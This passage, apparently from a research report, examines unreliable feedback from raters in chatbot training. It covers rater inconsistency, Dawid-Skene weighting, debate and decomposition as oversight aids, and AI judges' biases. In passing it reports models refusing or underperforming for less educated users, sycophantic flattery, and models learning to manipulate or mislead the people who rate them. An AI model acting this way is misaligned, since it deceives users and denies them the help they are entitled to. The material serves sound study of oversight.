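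*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) nevertheless recommends repeating questions to check whether raters agree with themselves. The industry usually compares raters with experts, which the paper argues can take too many samples when people are judging preferences. This is plausible, because careful people often disagree about two similar answers, so one disagreement with an expert is weak evidence of poor rating. Repeating questions also takes less work, since nobody has to determine the right answer. It is less suitable for young children, who may take a repeated question as a hint that they were wrong.

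### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers found pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a contradiction when the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found contradictions in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

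Some of the contradictions are hard to defend. In one exchange, a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One person saw this exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request reworded.

Other differences are more understandable. The same person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers examined 44 contradictions in PRISM in which the prompt and answer were identical. They judged that the content gave people no plausible basis for a preference in 25 cases, and that people had made up a preference on the spot in 14.

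The 36% probably overstates how often people contradicted themselves in PluriHarms. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers thought that in four of those pairs, one prompt deserved a higher harm score than the other. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points, which is still a lot for the same request in different words.

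The less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, so the contradictions did not cancel out. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

This doesn't prove the new verdicts were better. A person who scores every prompt at 100 never contradicts themselves, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from people who use only the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model. Still, a company that filters raters by consistency should expect the filter to change what its model learns about harm as well as reduce noise.

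Demographics, political ideology, psychological traits and behaviour explained almost none of the differences in how consistently people rated, so a company could not have used them to predict who would be inconsistent. Contradictions also persisted among people who passed attention checks. A company therefore has to look at somebody's ratings to learn whether they rate consistently.

Consistency checks also miss people who apply the wrong standard every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Both can rate consistently while judging different qualities.

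### Estimating reliability without known answers

Planted comparisons are expensive when only an expert can say which answer is right. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating people's error rates without any known answers. It requires several people to rate the same items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas, which for pairwise comparisons amount to these steps:

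1. Guess which answer is better in every comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each rater's error rates, both when A is better and when B is.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

In practice, the guesses are probabilities. Step 3 calculates them like this:

P(A is better) ∝ π_A × Π P(rater's choice, if A is better)

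Here π_A is the share of all comparisons in which A is better, and Π means multiplying over everyone who rated the comparison. Repeating the calculation for B and dividing each result by the sum of the two gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The best rater picks B and the others pick A, so a majority vote would choose A. The method instead multiplies the odds from each rating. The best rater's pick gives odds of 9 to 1 for B, and the other two picks together give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for A. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the ratings, the combined odds are 9 / 2.25 = 4 to 1 for B, which gives B an 80% chance of being better.

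The method can find the best rater because accurate raters agree with each other more often, as long as their mistakes are independent. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of comparisons. A 90% rater and a 60% rater agree on 58%, and two 60% raters agree on 52%. With at least three raters, the method can calculate each rater's accuracy from these rates of agreement.

Estimating separate error rates for good and bad answers is particularly useful with yes-sayers. In the earlier example, a user who judged only 30% of answers gave a thumbs up to 94% of good ones and 76% of bad ones. Her thumbs up is weak evidence, because a good answer is only 1.24 times as likely to get one as a bad answer. For the user who judged 90% of answers, a good answer is 2.9 times as likely to get one. A bad answer is four times as likely as a good one to get a thumbs down from either user, because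 both give a thumbs down only when they have judged the answer. The yes-sayer's rare thumbs down therefore deserve full weight.

A single reliability weight for each rater would lose this information. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation of 12 raters who all leaned towards saying no, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With three ratings per item, the Dawid-Skene method recovered 88.1% of the correct labels, while majority voting and a single weight per rater each recovered 79.4%. In another simulation, *STABLEVAL* (2026) found that majority voting became unstable with a mix of strict and lenient raters, and that the Dawid-Skene method was much more stable.

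Later methods also estimate how hard each item is. In one called GLAD, the chance that a rater is right is:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. If β is zero, every rater guesses, regardless of ability. Accounting for β could keep a company from marking the father as a bad rater just because he was asked about a book that hardly anyone had read, but the company still wouldn't learn what happens in chapter six.

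### Training with reliability weights

Huang and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene method to train language models, an approach they call Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They allowed three labels: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. After estimating each rater's error rates, they dropped the comparisons that the method classified as ties. They gave the remaining comparisons more weight in training when reliable raters agreed. With five equally reliable raters, a 5–0 split counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 split.

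One of their datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The average reliability score was 0.65, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three labels. Most of the raters who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons, so their scores are poor estimates of how good they were. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29%, which suggests that averaging had produced a winner in many comparisons where the evidence was weak.

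Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests on which a language model compares their answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, trained with direct preference optimization on MultiPref:

| Training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- |
| Simple averaging | 43.7% |
| Averaging, without the comparisons raters felt least sure about | 45.2% |
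| RGPO without the reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the extra weight for agreement | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 46.6% |

The reliability estimates account for most of the gain. Asking raters how sure they were and dropping the least certain comparisons is much simpler and achieved about half the gain, but people who can't judge an answer may still feel sure.

RGPO's effect varied a lot. When used with SimPO, another training method, RGPO raised the Qwen2.5-7B model's win rate on a second benchmark from 73% to 80%. With direct preference optimization, the same model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the second dataset did not identify its raters, so the researchers used each rating's position in the list to stand in for the rater's identity. Both benchmarks measure which answer a language model prefers, so they don't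 show whether the trained models became more accurate.

### When seven of ten raters share a bias

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose that seven of ten raters pick the more confident answer 95% of the time, and the other three pick the accurate answer 90% of the time. As with the well-calibrated chatbot described earlier, the more confident answer is the accurate one in 73% of comparisons.

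In the first step, the majority almost always picks the more confident answer. The method treats these choices as correct and scores the raters against them:

| Raters | How often they are right | How often the method thinks they are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven who follow confidence | 71% | 95% |
| Three who judge accuracy | 90% | 68% |

In a comparison where the confident answer is wrong, seven raters might vote for it and three against. A simple vote count would at least show that 30% of the raters disagreed, but the method, using its estimated error rates, puts the odds in favour of the wrong answer at tens of millions to one. Repeating the steps doesn't change this, because the new guesses match the old ones, and adding more comparisons would only raise the odds further.

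Known answers can help if the company uses them to set the raters' starting error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with 400 human labels for two language models that were classifying code comments, then ran the usual steps. A company that did the same with the ten raters would start with their true accuracies of 71% and 90%. In the seven-to-three comparison, the accurate answer would now come out ahead, with a 60% chance of being right.

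But the lead would not last. When the method rescored the raters on comparisons without known answers, it would put the seven at about 83% and the three at about 82%, so the seven would easily outvote the three again. To prevent this, the company would have to keep the error rates fixed at what the known answers showed. It should also count the seven as far fewer than seven independent votes, since they nearly always make the same mistake.

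Experiments with AI judges show that extra judges can add little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) combined the verdicts of nine language models and found that the Dawid-Skene method did about as well as majority voting. On one dataset, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time and majority voting 72.0%. On the other three, the two methods were within a percentage point. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although the human labels had no majority on 22 of those. People may share fewer mistakes than language models do, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that checks based on agreement would also miss a bias that human raters share.

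The three outvoted raters may also have different values. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to DICES, a dataset in which large groups of people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. The method treated legitimate minority disagreement as incompetence and moved its estimates towards "unsafe". It assumes that every item has one right answer, so it can't distinguish a person who misjudged a conversation from one who has a different idea of what is safe.

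### Which failures each tool can fix

Deference is the hardest failure to correct, because deferential raters all err in the same direction and can be perfectly consistent. A company could measure it by repeating the Bangalore experiment with a chatbot, replacing the degraded video with planted bad answers. If raters approved of more bad answers when they knew the company had made the chatbot, the company could rely on ratings from people who believed it had no stake in the result.

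| Tool | Acquiescence | Deference | Inability to judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item-specific options | May reduce it | Little effect | No effect, unless "I can't tell" is an option |
| Reversed question | Measures it and corrects a group's approval rate | Misses it | Misses it |
| Planted answers | Identify raters who approve of bad answers | Measure it if the company also varies who seems to be asking | Show who can't judge, on the subjects tested |
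| Repeats in swapped order | Expose raters who always pick the same position | Miss it | Expose guessing, but not reliance on confidence or length |
| Dawid-Skene weights | Correct for it if each person rates enough answers | Fail if most raters defer | Help only if enough of the other raters can judge |

Most of these tools suit paid raters better than users. A company can give a paid rater 20 planted comparisons, but to test users the same way it would have to give them bad answers on purpose. The Dawid-Skene method needs several people to rate the same answer, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who probably won't rate it. The tools left for ordinary thumbs ratings are mainly better wording and reversed questions, which address acquiescence but can't show whether an invented chapter fooled the people who approved of it.

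## Giving raters help in judging answers

A company could use planted answers to find out that the girl's father can't judge summaries of books he hasn't read, but it would still need somebody to judge the summaries. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Researchers developed these methods mainly for people who will have to check models more capable than themselves, but the father has a similar problem.

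### Critique, debate and smaller questions

The simplest kind of help is a critique. A second model reads the question and the answer and lists possible problems. The rater checks the points they can, then rates the answer. A critic with the novel's text could show the father that no dog appears in chapter six and what happens instead. A critic without the text would be guessing, as he is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but it notes that critics sometimes invent problems.

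In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debate, which usually works like this:

1. Two copies of a model each get one of two opposing answers to defend.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each can attack what the other said earlier.
3. A judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.
4. If the debate is part of training, the debater whose answer won gets the reward.

Irving's team hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. The debater defending the dog would have to produce a passage about it, and the other debater could point out that no such passage exists.

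Decomposition means splitting a hard question into easier ones. A model might split "Is this summary accurate?" into "Who is in the first scene?" and "Does anything go missing?" People answer some of the smaller questions, the model answers the rest, and a person or a machine combines the answers. If the father had the book, he could check each point against a page or two instead of reading the whole chapter.

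### Debates with human judges

The best-known early result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered two-option questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The debaters had the stories and could quote them, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with a debate.

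These judges were better than typical raters. Khan's team trained 30 people and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The judges could also rely on genuine quotes, which many debates would not provide. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges instead of people and tested more subjects, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. But when the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone.

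Two later experiments recruited judges from Prolific. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges in each group to start with a false belief about the subject.

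| Experiment | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and colleagues, unaided → aided | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, before → after | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, before → after | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

The last gain was probably smaller than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so part of the rise may be a return towards chance. In two other groups that read debates in the same study, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Debate seems to help ordinary people, but with accuracy of about 60% they still make many mistakes.

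Combining judges helped a little more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and took a vote weighted by their confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Having judges talk the debate over in small groups did not help, as they were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it. A company that can afford several judges should probably have them vote separately.

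None of these experiments tested children or adults with low literacy. Carro and colleagues accepted only native English speakers with a 95% approval rate for earlier work on Prolific. The debate format would also be hard for weak readers. Two debaters could each write up to 100 words in each of three turns, so a judge might have to read 600 words to rate one claim. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a task took about 11 minutes on average. That may be reasonable for a paid rater, but few users would spend that long rating an answer.

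### Splitting up the question

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition with lay raters from Prolific, using questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had little confidence in its own answer. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the smaller questions where its confidence was low, and the model combined the answers into a final one.

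The change in accuracy, compared with unaided people, varied by subject. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual questions that needed a web search, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. It did not change on tests of whether somebody was being deceptive, because the model's breakdown covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and not whether anyone was behaving suspiciously. The main test had only 122 questions from eight sources, so each figure depends on few questions.

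The gain on long stories is also weak evidence about people's judgement. The model passed only 0.5% of the smaller questions about stories to people, so it probably achieved most of the improvement by itself. For the factual questions, it passed on nearly half of the smaller questions, so the 10-point gain there is better evidence that decomposition can help a lay rater.

Smaller questions should suit children and weak readers better than a long debate. A child who can't say whether a summary is accurate may be able to find out whether a page mentions a dog. But somebody has to give the child the page and choose questions that cover the likely mistakes.

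### Trusting the assistant too much

Any assistant that helps a rater can also mislead them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. Their ratings would then reflect the assistant's opinion rather than their own.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the single adviser often had this effect. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, half of them gave up the right answer. Across all sessions with an adviser, judges ended up agreeing with it 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so their discernment was only 21 percentage points.

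That adviser was wrong about half the time. Real assistants are right more often, which makes deferring to them more reasonable and their mistakes harder to catch. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could chat with a model they knew was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%.

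Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's own answer and did better on the questions the model got wrong. But their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. In a second study, checking a model's answers online made people more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

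An earlier experiment had been more encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people chatting with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy works well if people know some things that the model doesn't, but it doesn't protect them from the model's mistakes on subjects that are new to them.

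What the assistant shows people also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had Prolific workers check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The researchers compared nine kinds of help from a fact-checking model, and focused on 280 sentences where that model had low confidence and was right only 60% of the time.

| What the raters saw | When the model's verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
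| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71% accurate | 62% accurate |
| Search results and quotes only | 79% | 64% |
| Quotes, reasoning and the model's verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing only search results and quotes was the one approach that helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The short debate neither helped nor did harm, possibly because raters ignored it.

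The best kind of help also changed as people gained experience. In a later round, raters from the same pool were 83% accurate without help on the full set of sentences, up from 75%. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep testing whether its help was still useful.

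Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. The gain was 17 points on questions the model got right, but a statistically insignificant 5 points on those it got wrong. People also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

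These results suggest that raters should see evidence before a verdict, if they see a verdict at all. But evidence takes effort to read, so people who read with difficulty may follow the verdict even more often than these raters did. Reading the quotes aloud might help, though none of these researchers tested it.

### A yes-sayer in a debate

A single adviser doesn't help a rater who agrees with whatever they hear, because the rater will accept the advice whether it is right or wrong. In a debate, the rater hears two opposed claims and can't accept both. This should make debate safer for uncritical raters, but that is an inference from how debates work. None of these studies measured how prone the judges were to agree with what they heard.

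Suppose that 40% of raters agree with any adviser, and that everyone else picks the accurate answer 70% of the time. In a debate, assume that the uncritical raters go along with whoever speaks last and that the company shuffles the order. The accurate answer would then get these shares of the choices:

| | Share choosing the accurate answer |
| --- | --- |
| Single adviser argues for the accurate answer | 82% |
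| Single adviser argues for the wrong answer | 42% |
| Debate in shuffled order | 62% |

If the adviser is right half of the time, average accuracy is 62% with either method. But with the single adviser, most raters choose the wrong answer whenever the adviser supports it. In the debate, most raters still choose the accurate answer, because shuffling the order makes the uncritical raters' choices random.

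An adviser that is right 90% of the time would raise average accuracy to 78%, compared with 62% for the debate. But the reward model would still learn the adviser's mistakes.

Shuffling protects only against a preference for one position. Earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and showed each debate in both orders.

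Eloquence is harder to deal with. If the uncritical 40% all choose the more eloquent debater, and that debater is defending the wrong answer, the accurate answer's share of the votes falls back to 42%. Khan and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and increasingly so as they became more skilled. With a single adviser, more persuasion made the judges less accurate. The debate result is encouraging, but the judges in those tests were AI models that could see which quotes were genuine. A child who ignores the quotes and likes the funnier debater would not get that help.

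Raters might still defer when judging a debate, as people in Bangalore did when choosing between two videos. A rater who believes that one debater speaks for the company may side with that debater. The company could reduce this risk by telling raters, truthfully, that both debaters are copies of the same model and that the company has no favourite.

The experiments give this argument some indirect support. Recchia and colleagues found that people deferred less to the model when they saw both sides. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with a single adviser and in 9% of debates. Researchers could test the argument directly by measuring each rater's acquiescence with reversed questions and checking whether the most acquiescent raters benefited most from replacing the adviser with a debate.

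### Letting a model do the rating

A company could also replace uncritical raters with a model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model reads a principle and two answers to the same prompt, then picks the answer that better fits the principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices, just as they would on people's comparisons.

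This could help the girl. One principle might be to prefer an answer that admits the chatbot hasn't seen a text over one that invents the text's contents. The rating model could apply this without having read chapter six, because the conversation would show that nobody had given the chatbot the chapter. A compliment about asking great questions also wouldn't raise the model's rating of an answer, at least in theory.

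Models can be uncritical raters too. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. These rates are very close to those in the earlier example of a user who judged only 30% of answers. The models' overall accuracy still looked high because more than 90% of the feedback was valid.

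A majority vote among the 14 models rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected raised this to 31%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. This fits the earlier calculation that a rare thumbs down from a rater who approves almost everything should get full weight. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be stricter.

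The models' leniency might suggest that they are acquiescent as people are. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this on five models, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question appeared in several forms. For example, a neutral form asked whether a clause was valid or void, while others asked whether it was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether the model disagreed.

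Braun expected models to say yes more often, but in English they said no more often. When a neutral question was reworded as a yes-no question, all five models became more likely to choose the option that "no" stood for. Four of the five also said no to the "disagree" version more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no", whatever it means. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

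The comparison has a weakness, however. The neutral question always listed the "yes" option first, so a preference for the first option could have made the later answers look like a shift towards no. The reversed-question formula from the section on adults avoids this problem. In Braun's English results, Llama-3.1-8B said yes to 67% of the "agree" questions and 59% of the "disagree" questions:

a = 0.67 + 0.59 − 1 = 0.26

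By this measure, the model leaned towards "yes". The same calculation gives 0.20 to 0.30 for three of the other models and about −0.02 for GPT-4o. So the answers depend on the wording, as Braun says, but the lean towards "no" may come from the choice of baseline.

In newer tests, some models leaned toward answering yes and others toward no. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on logic questions with words such as "probably" and "might". Claude Opus 4.7 was 25 percentage points less accurate when the right answer was yes than when it was no, and GPT-5.4-mini was 34 points less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 points less accurate when the right answer was no, and some small models answered yes to almost every question. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so models may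 do better with it on.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. Sonnet 4.6 answered yes 24% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", and 85% of the time when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". The second wording asks the same thing but can sound like an invitation to agree.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire with many reversed items. Some models tended to choose high numbers and others low ones, whatever the item said. This habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. It was weaker in the most capable models but still present. Rating somebody else's answer is very different from answering questions about one's own personality,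 so the habit may be weaker in ratings.

AI judges are also biased when they compare two answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias, and most judges, including strong ones, showed several. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate judges changed their choice less often when the two answers swapped places, but all of them still did sometimes. Adding more judges helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

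Debate does not reliably help AI judges either. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. When three copies of Sonnet 4 discussed their answers, a copy that alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with only 18% for a copy that alone had the wrong answer.

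Replacing uncritical people with a model therefore exchanges one set of response habits for another, but a model's habits are easier to measure. A company can ask a model the same question in both directions, with the answers in both orders, thousands of times at little cost. Starting a new conversation each time also prevents the model from treating a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong, as a four-year-old might.

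## How much of this feedback should shape training

Even if a company rewords its questions, helps its raters and adds a model's judgements, it will still get ratings from people who can't judge what they are rating. It has to decide how much those ratings should shape the chatbot. The same share of them can do no harm in one case and reverse a ranking in another, so a fixed limit, such as 5% or 20% of the training data, would be easy to apply but wouldn't suit every case.

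### Why no percentage is safe

Suppose that one rater in five can't tell whether an answer is accurate. Raters compare two answers, and the more confident one is wrong.

| What the 20% do | What the other 80% do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say which answer was easier to follow | The same | Their ratings are as informative as anyone's |
| Guess which answer is accurate | Get it right 60% of the time | The accurate answer wins with 58% of the votes |
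| Pick the more confident answer | Get it right 60% of the time | The wrong answer wins with 52% |
| Pick the more confident answer | Get it right 80% of the time | The accurate answer wins with 64%, but loses on any kind of prompt where the 20% leave more than 37.5% of the ratings |

The share of uncritical raters is the same in every row. The result depends on what the company asked raters, whether their mistakes lean in the same direction, how good the other raters are, and whether prompts reveal who is rating. Cutting the group's share to 10% would fix the problem in the third row but not the fourth, because the group could still dominate the ratings on prompts that only its members write. In the simulated therapy chats, a model learned to single out a group that made up only 2% of users.

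The mix of raters can also change, so a limit on how much their feedback shapes training might not stay safe from one year to the next. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated Claude conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of misleading or overruling the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, but one possible reason is that different people were leaving ratings.

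The influence of this feedback on training can also be set by the weight of its reward rather than its share of the ratings. In Meta's experiment with hearts, even a weight of 0.1 on hearts slightly lowered the helpfulness reward.

A company could look for a limit that works for its own product by starting with no weight on these ratings, raising the weight in small steps, and testing each version on questions with known answers. Some of those questions should read as if children or second-language speakers had written them, so that the tests can reveal harm to those groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy for children from 80% to 75%, the company would need about 1,100 questions in the style of children for each version. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the raters changed.

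### Five uses, from safest to riskiest

What a company does with a rating matters more than how many ratings it uses.

| Use | What the rater can judge | Who suffers if the rating is mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding faults for staff to study | That something confused or bothered them | Staff, who lose a few minutes |
| Measuring clarity and tone | Whether they could follow the answer and how it came across | Users, if the company picks a worse version because of it |
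| Adjusting style for that user | How they like the chatbot to answer | Mostly the rater |
| Training a shared reward model | Only the qualities that tests show they can judge | Potentially every user |
| Training directly on approval | Whether they enjoyed it | Potentially every user, and more so with each round |

Even very uncritical raters can help staff find faults. Take the earlier user who judges only 30% of answers and approves 76% of bad ones. If she rates 1,000 answers, half of them bad, she gives 150 thumbs down, 120 of them to bad answers. If staff instead read 150 of the answers she approved, they would find only about 67 bad ones. But she also approved 380 bad answers, so staff should also read a random sample of the answers she approved.

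Late complaints can be especially useful, so the product should make it easy for the girl to change her rating after her teacher marks the homework.

Ratings of clarity and tone can show whether one version of a chatbot is easier to follow than another. Using them to choose which version to release is riskier, because releasing whichever version scores best is a mild form of training. Trial users' approval helped the withdrawn GPT-4o update pass its final checks. It would be safer to compare clarity scores only between versions that have already passed tests of accuracy and sycophancy.

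Ratings can also change how the chatbot answers only the person who gave them. A user who prefers short sentences can have them without affecting anyone else. She is the best judge of which style suits her, and she can reverse the setting if it is visible. But some requests about style also affect content. If a user tells the chatbot to "stop saying you're not sure," she loses the warning that an answer may be wrong.

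Children may often want such changes. Among the pupils who designed their own chatbots, the youngest chose the highest confidence settings, but UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* advises developers not to present information to young users with unqualified confidence. A company could let children's ratings change the length, vocabulary and humour of answers, but not whether the chatbot admits uncertainty or disagrees. These style settings should also expire, since a style that suits a child at nine may annoy her at eleven.

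Once ratings train a shared reward model, a group's mistakes can affect people who never rated anything. A company could limit this by training one reward model on children's ratings of clarity and another on experts' ratings of accuracy. Adding the two rewards is risky, though, because a high clarity score can outweigh a low accuracy score. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3, an accurate but unclear answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity gets a total of 0.7, while an invented but very clear answer that scores 0 and 3 gets 0.9.

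It would be safer to check explanations for accuracy first and use children's clarity ratings only to choose between those that pass. The ratings could then reward a false explanation only if the accuracy check had missed it.

The riskiest use of this feedback is to train a model repeatedly on raw approval, as Williams and colleagues did with simulated users. This would be safe only if users' ratings reflected everything that matters about an answer, including facts they can't check and effects that appear weeks later. Experts can't judge all of that either. Jokes and bedtime stories might be an exception, because enjoyment is most of the point. Even there, the model could learn to end every story on a cliffhanger so that the child asks for another.

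### Should companies leave these ratings out?

The simplest policy would be to discard ratings from children and anyone else who probably can't judge quality. The main argument for this is that training on their ratings may harm the raters themselves, for example by giving them more invented chapters. According to Privacy International's *Beyond algorithms*, UNICEF has warned that chatbots are more sycophantic than people and could heavily shape children's beliefs and sense of identity. Training on children's approval could make both problems worse.

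If a company discards children's ratings, its chatbot will be trained to answer children using adults' ratings alone. Adults may like a dense, thorough explanation that a nine-year-old can't follow. A reward model trained without children's ratings of clarity has to extrapolate from what adults find clear.

Some chatbots have already served less educated people and second-language speakers worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions with short biographies of imaginary users. The models were less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions when the biography included both, compared with less than 4% when there was no biography. These models are more than two years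 old, and real users rarely provide a biography, so the gap in current products could be quite different.

Ratings from these users may not close such a gap. The users could complain about a refusal or a condescending tone, but someone who gets a wrong answer can't see that another user got the right one. This evidence therefore supports testing chatbots with many kinds of users more than it supports training on those users' ratings.

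Another argument for leaving out children's ratings is that, according to *Child Centric AI*, children cannot meaningfully consent to extensive data collection. Some children are uneasy about it too. In UNICEF's *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI*, a teenager in Malaysia said that ChatGPT can help people who don't know something, but "in the long-run they steal our data".

The rating buttons make consent harder to obtain because OpenAI and Anthropic can both use the whole conversation attached to a rating. A child who presses the button without thinking about the answer has probably not thought about her data either. An adult who has difficulty reading may not be able to read the privacy notice that explains this use of conversations.

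Hirmer and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on illiterate communities, where outsiders can take data and give nothing back. But they object just as strongly to excluding these communities, because language technology then fails to represent or benefit them. They recommend getting consent, keeping identities confidential and giving the community ownership of its data, which they say rarely happens.

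The consent problem is also smaller for the safer uses. A company can measure clarity by storing only the child's answer and which version she was using, but it usually needs the conversation as well to investigate a fault or train a reward model.

A model trained on approval may also learn to manipulate the people who give it. Companies may train on it anyway because, as Williams and colleagues note, user feedback is free. They also warn that some people may rate dishonestly to encourage harmful behaviour, and such people could presumably pose as children. *Child Centric AI* rules out using children's data to increase engagement at the expense of their wellbeing. But Williams and colleagues expect any feedback to be open to manipulation to some extent, so the risk of manipulation is a reason not to train directly on anybody's approval.

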